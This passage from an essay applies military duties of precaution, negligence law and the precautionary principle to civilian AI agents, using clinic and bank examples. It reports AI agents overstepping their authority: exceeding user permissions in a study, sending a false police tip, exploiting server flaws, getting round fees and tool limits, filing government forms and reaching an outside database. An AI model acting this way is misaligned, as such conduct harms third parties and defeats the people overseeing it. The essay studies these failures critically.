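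People may be worse than software at approving actions, as Anthropic's study of coding testers suggested. A receptionist's signature does little for the patient if the clinic requires it only to have somebody to blame. It protects the patient if the receptionist has time, new evidence and the power to refuse, and the clinic is responsible for providing all three.

### Developer, deployer, user and agent

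In the clinic, the user is the manager who gave the instruction. The table divides the precautions by who controls what they require.

| Party | What it controls | Precautions it is best placed to take |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and what customers learn about the model | Training the model to stop in doubt; measuring how often it fails; disclosing known failures |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions, connected data and staffing | Replacing deletion with archiving; connecting the identity register; enforcing a delay; providing a stop that works |
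| User | The instruction and the knowledge of its purpose | Describing the result needed; answering the agent's questions; reporting mistakes |
| Agent | The next tool call | Comparing the records, asking and stopping, though any duty to ensure this belongs to the other three |

Some precautions are open to more than one party. A developer can train a model not to delete patient records, and a deployer can remove the delete tool. If neither does, one's failure doesn't excuse the other's, because the patient needed only one of them to act.

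A deployer can meet its duty only if it knows what the system does and how it can fail. The SIPRI workshop listed six things that the user of an autonomous weapon should know, including what the weapon might strike, which surroundings affect its performance, how and when a person can intervene, and the risk that it misidentifies a target. Several participants thought it unreasonable to expect users to know the programming in depth. Similarly, a clinic cannot be expected to understand how a developer trained a model, but it can act on a plain statement that the model confuses siblings' files in a certain share of cases. A developer that has measured such a failure and doesn't disclose it withholds information the clinic needs to take care, and should bear more of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

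### When an agent exceeds its authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exceeded what a user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. A deployer might hope to limit its responsibility to what it instructed the agent to do, which would leave someone else to answer for actions like these.

The researchers, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and office work. For each task they wrote an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeded its authority if it took any listed action, whether or not harm followed. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests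 consulting a forum. The agent oversteps if it publishes sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, even if it then reports the right fix.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Nothing blocked the forbidden actions, but every task had an authorised way to finish. A simulated user answered questions if the agent asked.

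Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so completing the task was no sign of good conduct. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in their material (23.5% versus 17.6%).

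Two results bear on who should answer for overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so the rate depends on the deployer's choice of harness as well as on the developer's model. Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, but it is still a correlation, and may partly arise because agents were already being more careful in the runs where they asked.

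The count is probably conservative in one respect, because it includes only the actions on each list. An AI model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human about overstepping in 97 of the 100 runs the human checked. The tasks were short, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for days.

The larger limitation for third parties is that the definition treats authority as the user's permission. If the clinic's manager approves the list and the agent deletes the twin's record, the agent has stayed within its authority, but the patient has still lost her file. To meet its duty to her, a deployer therefore has to make sure that what it authorises is safe for her, as well as keep the agent within its authority.

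### Negligence and the unforeseen path

In English and American law, a person who sues for negligence must generally prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The twin would have a fairly strong case against the clinic if she were injured, because a clinic owes its patients a duty of care, and deleting records without first doing an easy identity lookup fails Hand's comparison of burden and risk.

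She can sue the developer even though she never bought anything from it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a car maker liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was injured when a wheel collapsed. Under that ruling, a maker that can foresee danger to people other than its buyer owes them care too. Her case against the developer is still harder, because the developer would probably argue that its model was reasonably safe and that the clinic caused the loss by giving the model a delete tool without a backup. A court might then divide the responsibility.

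A person harmed when an AI agent deletes her data cannot sue the agent, which has no legal personality and no money. Employers are liable for their employees' careless acts even when the employers themselves were careful, but software is not an employee, and courts cannot simply assume that the rule applies. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to find a careless decision by a person or company that led to the deletion. The evidence would be in logs that the defendants hold.

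Developers may also argue that nobody could have foreseen how the harm came about. Agents are good at finding unexpected ways to complete a task, so this defence, if accepted, would excuse developers in many cases.

A Scottish case suggests why it should usually fail. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps into the tent, and it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the workers liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving paraffin lamps within reach of children.

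The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5, which reached a real company's database by publishing malicious code that outside systems then installed. Unauthorised access to outsiders' systems is the obvious danger of running hacking tests with an open internet connection, though perhaps no one at Anthropic could have predicted this particular sequence. Isolating the test would have prevented such access by any route.

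Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. If foreseeing that "the agent might do something bad" were sufficient, developers would be liable for everything. The description has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "the agent may delete the wrong patient's record" suggests looking up the record first and keeping a backup. If an agent caused a kind of harm that had suggested no precaution to anyone beforehand, the developer would have a fair defence, at least the first time.

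AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A clinic therefore could not use this defence against the twin. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not decide cases like those above.

A 2024 European Union directive extends product liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that its maker was careless. The directive covers destroyed data only if the data had no professional use, so the twin could not claim for the loss of the clinic's record. She could claim if a doctor who lacked the record gave her penicillin and she had an allergic reaction.

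### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved killing, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

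That assignment had the model choose its own task on a page picked at random. Almost any task is harmless on a shop's search page, but the most natural task on a page that asks the public about a murder is to send in a tip. Somebody had to separate the two kinds of page before the model started, or make sure that no form it filled in could reach anyone. The model might not have exceeded its authority by Zhang and colleagues' definition, since its instructions were to perform a task on the page.

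The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates this to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The department then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to police. Nothing suggests that it misled an investigation, but the website's spam filter was the precaution that worked, and it belonged to the people at risk.

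The department said in its statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting round a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

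Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around restrictions when it can't complete a task as given, and says it is changing its training to reduce this. That doesn't explain the tip well, because there is no report of a restriction blocking the model. A model trained to respect restrictions might still send a false tip through an open form. Cutting off live access addresses that problem directly, and only the company could take that precaution.

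### Looking for the harm afterwards

Article 57 sets no test for assessment, the last step of the targeting cycle. Yet a commander who never learns that earlier strikes hit the wrong buildings cannot sensibly estimate what the next one will do. Article 87 of the same Protocol requires commanders to suppress breaches by their forces and report them to the authorities.

The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, has proposed "iterative assessment" of military AI. Armed forces would keep evaluating a system while they use it and apply the results to later decisions, instead of relying on a single review before it enters service. This approach suits AI agents because a deployer can change the model, tools or data in an afternoon and invalidate its earlier tests.

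Investigation also affects blame. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that an unintended incident does not violate the law of war if nobody intended or foresaw it and the party had taken enough care. After a first incident, a second of the same kind is no longer unforeseen. This gives a company a reason not to investigate, because it can claim it did not expect what it never discovered. The remedy is to judge the company by what a reasonable investigation would have found.

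Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents shows how hard a reasonable search can be. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. But it relied on an AI agent for the search and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious.

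The company deserves credit for the scale of that search and for publishing the failure of the first one. Still, nobody noticed the January break-in for about seven months, and the discovery came from preparing records for an outsider, which is a good argument for giving outsiders routine access. The final review also used one Claude model to judge the conduct of others, so it could have missed problems that all of them overlook.

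Companies may soon have less choice about reporting. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". According to the same article, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. Anthropic did not name an agency in its report, so both details need better confirmation. A task force's demand is weaker than a statute, which could set a deadline and a penalty.

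Whatever the authorities require, the people affected should hear about a mistake first, because they may be able to limit the damage. A patient who knows that her file is missing can tell her doctor about the allergy herself. The clinic therefore has limited time to investigate. If the archive erases its contents after a year, a clinic that reviews the agent's log once a year may discover the mistake after the record is gone. A review in the first week, and another each month, would leave time to find the twin, tell her and restore her file.

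## Where the rules fail in civilian settings

Even if the clinic finds the twin in time and restores her file, it has risked her medical history without her consent. The lack of consent would hardly matter in war, because Article 57 places duties on people whom the law already permits to harm some bystanders. A clinic or a bank has no such permission. If a designer copies the permission along with the duties, third parties could end up with less protection than civilian law gives them now.

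### Harm that the law permits

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot and knows that a family lives next door. If the attack passes the proportionality test and the commander has taken all feasible precautions, it is lawful, and nobody has to ask the family's permission. In a 2024 report on the state of the law, the ICRC calls the violence these rules allow "unthinkable in other circumstances".

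Civilian law generally requires consent, legal authority or necessity before one person may knowingly harm another. Police officers have much less legal authority to do so than soldiers. The ICRC describes the rules for police as more restrictive than the rules of combat because they make force a last resort. Under United Nations principles of 1990, officers may fire at people only to meet a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, but a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would be committing a crime.

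*The Effects of Paradigm Shifts on the Rules* points out that necessity and proportionality have different meanings in policing and in war, so even the shared vocabulary is misleading. Police must weigh harm to the suspect, but the proportionality test for a military attack doesn't count harm to enemy soldiers. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. In such a case the passengers would probably die anyway and people on the ground might be saved, so shooting down the plane would easily pass a test of excessive harm. The court held that outside war the state may not kill innocent passengers on that reasoning.

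Precaution still matters under these stricter rules. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied something very close to a duty of target verification. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had made too little allowance for their intelligence being wrong.

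Medicine relies mainly on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even for an operation that will probably help her, and has to tell her about the serious risks first. If she arrives unconscious, doctors may give urgent treatment without asking, but they should leave anything that can wait. Consent covers only the person who gives it, so a clinic's manager can accept the risk of losing the clinic's staff rota, but can't accept on a patient's behalf the risk of losing her allergy record.

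This contrast can be overstated for remote risks spread over many people. Anyone who builds a motorway can predict that people will die on it, and Hand's formula lets a company omit a precaution whose burden exceeds the expected harm it would prevent. An agent that needed consent from everybody it might conceivably affect could not send an email. These arguments are much weaker when the deployer already knows that an action has a one-in-three chance of destroying a particular patient's only record.

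Civilian law also sometimes makes people pay for harm they were justified in causing. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept a steamship tied to a dock in Duluth during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay $500. The law of armed conflict gives the family beside the depot no such claim if the attack was lawful.

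The duties to check, to choose less harmful means and to stop still apply in civilian life, but the permission to cause harm that accompanies them in war does not. Before an agent does something likely to harm an identifiable third party, its deployer should be able to point to consent, legal authority or necessity. The precautions are required in addition, and a deployer that relies on necessity should expect to pay for the damage.

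### Is deleting data an attack?

Most of the precautions apply only to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. It isn't obvious that deleting a file is violent. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) reviews what governments have published on this. By the end of 2025, 36 states had issued a national position on international law in cyberspace, and fewer still had addressed the two questions most relevant here.

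| Question | Narrow view | Broad view | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a cyber operation an attack? | Expected physical harm or its equivalent: 6 states | Disabling a system can be enough: 12 states | 6 states |
| Are digital data an "object" that the law protects? | No: 2 states | Yes: 7 states | 2 states |

Israel takes the narrow view of attacks. It would count cutting the power to a military airfield as an attack if this is expected to make an aircraft crash. One state takes a broad view and counts any operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Schmitt (2024) quotes Denmark's position that data "do not in general constitute an object" and Costa Rica's position that civilian data do. Denmark accepts that deleting data may still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. On Denmark's view, the law might protect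 the twin's record because a doctor without it could give her penicillin, but not for the record's own sake.

In an example from Biggio and Kastelic, an army plans to release data-wiping software into the power grid that serves two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. If the planners expect the software to delete data without physically damaging anything, releasing it is not an attack under the narrow view, and the detailed rules on verification and excessive harm do not apply. Under the broad view, all of these rules apply. Software that spreads uncontrollably through both kinds of data would then be unlawful, and the army might have to delete the military data instead of destroying the building if that would endanger civilians less.

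The general duty of constant care applies on either view, because it covers all military operations. The ICRC reads it as ruling out operations that target civilian data or ignore side effects on civilians. It adds that armies may not direct cyber operations at medical facilities. A clinic's records therefore have some protection in war whichever view a government takes, though the duty of constant care gives an officer much less guidance than Article 57's detailed clauses.

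*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) covers software that chooses its own actions during a cyber conflict, sometimes within seconds, without a person approving each one. Margulies would extend the precautions beyond attacks. He argues that a state should take feasible precautions whenever the law requires its response to be proportionate, including when it responds to another state's breach without using force. He says part of this describes where the law is heading, not what it already requires. The state would map the other side's network in advance, have a second system monitor the first, and regularly review how the software performs. It would also help repair the damage, for example by supplying a patch to other countries whose networks the software had affected.

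Some of these limits can be built into the software. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, also spread to other computers, but it did damage only where it found a particular Siemens program, and it was set to expire in June 2012. Programmers can narrow an effect in advance like this when they know exactly what they want to hit, but the clinic's manager doesn't have that knowledge.

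Designers of civilian agents have no reason to take up the dispute over attacks, because a patient loses the same information whether or not lawyers call it an object. Constant care is the better model for when the duty begins, and Article 57's clauses can supply the detail. Schmitt proposes that states protect essential civilian functions, whatever infrastructure they depend on. A deployer could likewise set the level of care by what people use the data for. The duty should also include repair, which Article 57 doesn't mention, because people can often restore data, unlike lives.

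### An agent has no enemies

In war, planners who correctly identify a military objective may aim at it, and the remaining questions are about everyone and everything nearby. The clinic's agent could correctly identify a duplicate file and still have no right to delete it, because several people may have a stake in it.

| Who has a stake | What they could lose | Who can agree to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
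| The patient | A note that staff entered only in this copy | The patient |
| A laboratory | The file number to which it sends her results | The laboratory |
| The public, through a health regulator | Records that the law tells clinics to keep for some years | Nobody at the clinic |
| The other side in a lawsuit | Evidence that a court has ordered the clinic to preserve | The court |

These people are neither enemies nor exactly bystanders. Their rights overlap, and only some of them can give permission. Sorting the records into "duplicates" and "not duplicates" leaves all of this out. Asking whether an action has a hostile target leaves it out too. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police had no hostile target, but bereaved families still had an interest in what the police received.

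Military lawyers could fairly answer that the line between civilian and military isn't always clear in war either. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a data centre may serve both an army and a pension office. Some civilian AI agents also face opponents. A bank's agent looks for thieves, and a security agent looks for intruders.

But even a thief is not a military enemy. The law lets soldiers attack members of the opposing army because of who they are, whatever they are doing, whereas nobody loses a bank account just for belonging to a suspicious category. The bank needs a reason connected to the particular payment, and normally has to release the money if that reason turns out to be wrong. The ICRC complains that some governments too easily strip schools and workplaces of protection because they benefit the enemy in some way. A deployer who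 writes an exception for "bad actors" into an agent's instructions should expect it to expand in the same way.

Target verification therefore still applies, but the agent has to do more than confirm that it has the right record. It also needs to establish who has rights in the record and whether the people who can waive those rights have done so. The doubt rule is easy to adapt. The agent should presume that somebody else has a stake in the record until it has evidence to the contrary.

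### Profit in place of military need

The word "feasible" in the treaty allows an attacker to weigh military considerations, often including the lives of his own troops, against a precaution. A company that skips a second check is usually saving money. If it substitutes profit for military need, it gives its own convenience a weight that the drafters reserved for war.

According to the ICRC, some states already treat military precautions as a policy option instead of an obligation, while others define military advantage broadly and don't count long-term damage as harm. A company has the same temptations, and it can put a price on its own advantage far more easily than on a stranger's loss.

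Even so, staff time has to count for something. If the clinic's receptionist spends 25 hours telephoning patients about duplicates, she isn't answering calls from people who are ill. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about public spending. In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission says that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. Sunstein (2003) replies in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage people's health.

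English law on workplace safety offers a compromise. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered a miner who had died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The employer had to do what was "reasonably practicable", and the court held that it could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, the employer may omit a precaution only if

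B > k × P × L

where B, P and L are the burden, probability and loss in Hand's formula, and k is a number well above 1. The courts have not fixed a value, but suppose k is 10. The clinic could then skip its $5 telephone call only if the chance of a mistake were below one in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000.

The multiplier should apply only to the deployer's own money. Other patients who lose time with the clinic are third parties too, so the clinic can weigh their loss against the twin's at full value. With that change, the duty to take feasible precautions still works in civilian life. An expensive precaution is still feasible, and a deployer who skips it has to show that its cost is out of all proportion to the risk.

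### The rent payment that the bank held

The doubt rule depends on restraint being the safer mistake for the people it protects. Soldiers who hold their fire usually spare civilians, though there are exceptions, such as when a missile crew is about to fire on a town. AI agents in civilian settings often have no option that is safe by default. For example, an agent that screens laboratory results may suppress an alert about dangerously high potassium because most such readings come from damaged samples, but if the reading is genuine, the patient's heart could stop.

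Or suppose a bank uses an agent to stop fraud. A tenant is behind on her rent, and a court has let her stay in her flat if she pays $1,200 by five o'clock on Friday. She sends the money at noon. The landlord has just changed banks, so the payment is going to a new account. The agent estimates a 30% chance that a thief has stolen her login and puts the payment on hold.

The bank can lift the hold with one click, so from its position the action is fully reversible. After five o'clock the tenant may lose her home, and nothing that the bank does on Monday will necessarily get it back. Suppose that eviction would do $15,000 of harm, and that a theft would cost $1,200, which the bank would refund. If f is the probability of fraud, keeping the hold past the deadline is better than releasing the money only if

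f × 1,200 > (1 − f) × 15,000

which means that f must be above about 93%. At 30%, keeping the hold has an expected cost of $10,500, and releasing the money has an expected cost of $360.

The bank's own costs, however, favor holding the payment. The bank pays for the theft but not for the eviction, and a wrongly held payment may cost it only a $5 call to customer service. If it counts only the theft and the call, it will hold any payment with more than a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent, and an agent that makes the tenant homeless may be working exactly as the bank intended.

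The agent still has good reason to hold the payment at noon, because the hold does her almost no harm until five o'clock and the bank can use the time to telephone her. If there is an 80% chance that she answers and settles the matter, and the bank releases the payment at the deadline if she doesn't, the expected loss falls from $360 to $72. If somebody is instead sending $40,000 of savings to a new account with no deadline, and a delay would do only $50 of harm, a 0.2% chance of theft is enough to justify a much longer hold.

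The tenant is the bank's customer, and the bank has undertaken to carry out her payments, so when it blocks one it is doing something to her. This weakens the objection that the bank has no general duty to rescue people from eviction, even though the law usually treats failing to help a stranger more leniently than harming one. The landlord, a third party, is also waiting for the money.

The agent still has a duty to take precautions, and that duty applies to refusals and delays as well as actions. The agent should find out what depends on the payment and when. A hold should expire before its effects on the customer become irreversible, unless someone with authority has reviewed the case and decided to extend it. "When in doubt, do nothing" is a sound rule for the clinic's deletions, where waiting does little harm, but it would be a bad general rule for agents.

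### Precaution against every risk

The bank's problem is a small example of an old dispute about environmental law. The precautionary principle, which has roots in German policy of the 1970s, is a rule for how governments should handle dangers that science has not settled. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, issued after a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

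Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people. If every possible risk to health triggers strict control, the principle forbids the nuclear plant, the coal plant and perhaps building neither. Similarly, a bank that had to avoid every serious risk could not hold the tenant's payment, release it or spend the afternoon trying to reach her.

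The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* but finds most of the existing replies inadequate. Some defenders require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, which doesn't help if both dangers meet the minimum, as theft and eviction do here. Another philosopher, Per Sandin, suggests considering only the danger that is salient in the context, so a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection and need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a serious side effect, and a fraud team that thinks only about fraud makes this mistake.

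Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that a regulator who restricts a chemical is also acting, just as the bank is when it blocks a payment. Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution requires very little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and every alternative might lead to one. Critics answer that such cases are easy and rare.

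Steel's reply is proportionality, though not in the military sense. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, proportionality has two requirements. A version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it recommends, and it must prefer cheaper precautions. "Prevent any serious loss" fails the first requirement in the tenant's case, because it rules out both holding the payment and releasing it. "Prevent the loss of a home" passes, because the refundable theft no longer triggers it, and the cheapest precaution is then a telephone call. This works only because someone has already ranked the two losses. If the payment were her life savings and a delay could also make her lose the flat, the bank would have to compare probabilities after all.

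The reviewer also complains that Steel seems to call damage irreversible when recovery merely takes a long time, without saying how long is too long. The complaint also applies to the tenant's case, since she may find another flat within months. The precautionary principle itself is still disputed. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects Martin Peterson's argument that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule.

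Sunstein's narrower proposal, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is that regulators who know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The bank's hold is such an option, with a premium close to zero at noon and about $10,500 after five o'clock. *Irreversibility* (2010) separates the value of keeping choices open from the loss of something unique. Keeping choices open can conflict with preventing such a loss, because the bank keeps its own choices open by letting the tenant lose their home.

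Sunstein's objection mostly does not apply to Article 57. The precautionary principle helps a regulator decide whether to allow an activity, whereas Article 57's duty of precaution applies to people who are about to act. It requires them to check, to prefer gentler means and to stop when they learn that they are wrong. They can do this under uncertainty, and they owe only what is feasible. The duty would become paralysing only if a designer extended the doubt rule to risks on every side. An agent does better to match its response to the strength of the evidence, as Sunstein also recommends for the weak principle. A faint suspicion justifies another look at the account, a stronger one justifies calling the customer, and only strong evidence justifies a hold that outlasts a deadline.

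### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Suppose the bank's agent screens ten million payments on the first of the month and wrongly holds 0.1% of them. Even at that low error rate, 10,000 people's payments don't arrive.

The average doesn't show who those people are. Suppose that a large letting company has just moved its account, that 20,000 of the payments are rent for its flats, and that the agent wrongly holds half of them, which accounts for all 10,000 errors. The error rate is 0.1% for the bank's customers as a whole, 50% for the company's tenants and zero for everyone else. The affected tenants will also all call at once. If the bank can handle 1,000 calls a day, the last tenant will wait ten days.

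Ordinary quality checks could easily miss this. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain one error on average, which a reviewer would probably attribute to chance, but a sample of 50 payments to recently changed accounts at large companies would contain about 25 errors if most of those payments went to this company. Reviewers therefore need to sample the decisions where the agent's mistakes are likely to share a cause.

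Scale has advantages too. If human clerks would have wrongly held 0.3% of the payments, the agent has spared 20,000 people. The bank can also correct every copy of its agent at once, whereas an army can't retrain all its soldiers overnight. A precaution that seems too expensive for one payment can be clearly feasible for ten million. If the correction takes an engineer two weeks and costs $20,000, that is $2 for each error it would have prevented that day.

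These advantages depend on somebody noticing the problem. The ICRC warns that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and in greater numbers. Clerks make mistakes for many different reasons, so if one refuses a tenant's payment, another may accept it, but a second copy of the same agent will probably refuse it again.

Article 57 works badly as a rule for individual payments because the expected harm of each one looks trivial. Article 36 of the Protocol is more suitable. It requires states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A deployer should assess the whole run in advance in the same way, including its worst effect on any one group. The duty to cancel should also apply to the whole run. Once 20 customers have confirmed that their payments to one company were genuine, the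 bank should suspend its other holds on payments to that company until a person has reviewed them. Releasing the money automatically would be unwise, since a thief with 20 accounts could supply the confirmations.

### Rules that armies often break

Armies often break the laws of war, so readers may wonder why a designer would copy them. The ICRC reports that deliberate violations are far too common and that terrible targeting mistakes happen much too frequently. It also credits the law with saving countless lives, but this is weak evidence because nobody has counted them and the ICRC has spent its history promoting these rules. However, breaches are much easier to see than compliance. A destroyed hospital is on the news within hours, while a strike that a commander calls off usually leaves no trace.

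More troubling, the rules could help people excuse harm. The ICRC fears that the law could turn into "a justification for violence" if governments do just enough to claim they have complied. A company could use a list of precautions in the same way, telling the twin that it owes her nothing because it verified, warned and reviewed. Civilian courts can counter this by finding a company careless even if it followed its own checklist.

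Enforcement is generally stronger in civilian settings than in war. A clinic, for example, answers to courts and regulators that can inspect its records, and its software can enforce some of the rules automatically by blocking a deletion until the waiting period is over. Clinics also don't face the pressures of battle, although the wish to finish quickly remains.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions suggest that rules are most likely to hold when inspectors can check compliance. According to the ICRC, states that joined the 1997 mine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban have destroyed many millions of stockpiled weapons, and the treaties have curbed production and use even among states that stayed out. Mines and other explosive remnants still reportedly killed or injured at least 4,710 people in 2022. But inspectors can see whether a stockpile exists, whereas they can rarely prove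 that a commander could feasibly have checked a target again. Similarly, it is much easier to verify that an AI agent has no delete tool than that it keeps a promise to delete carefully.
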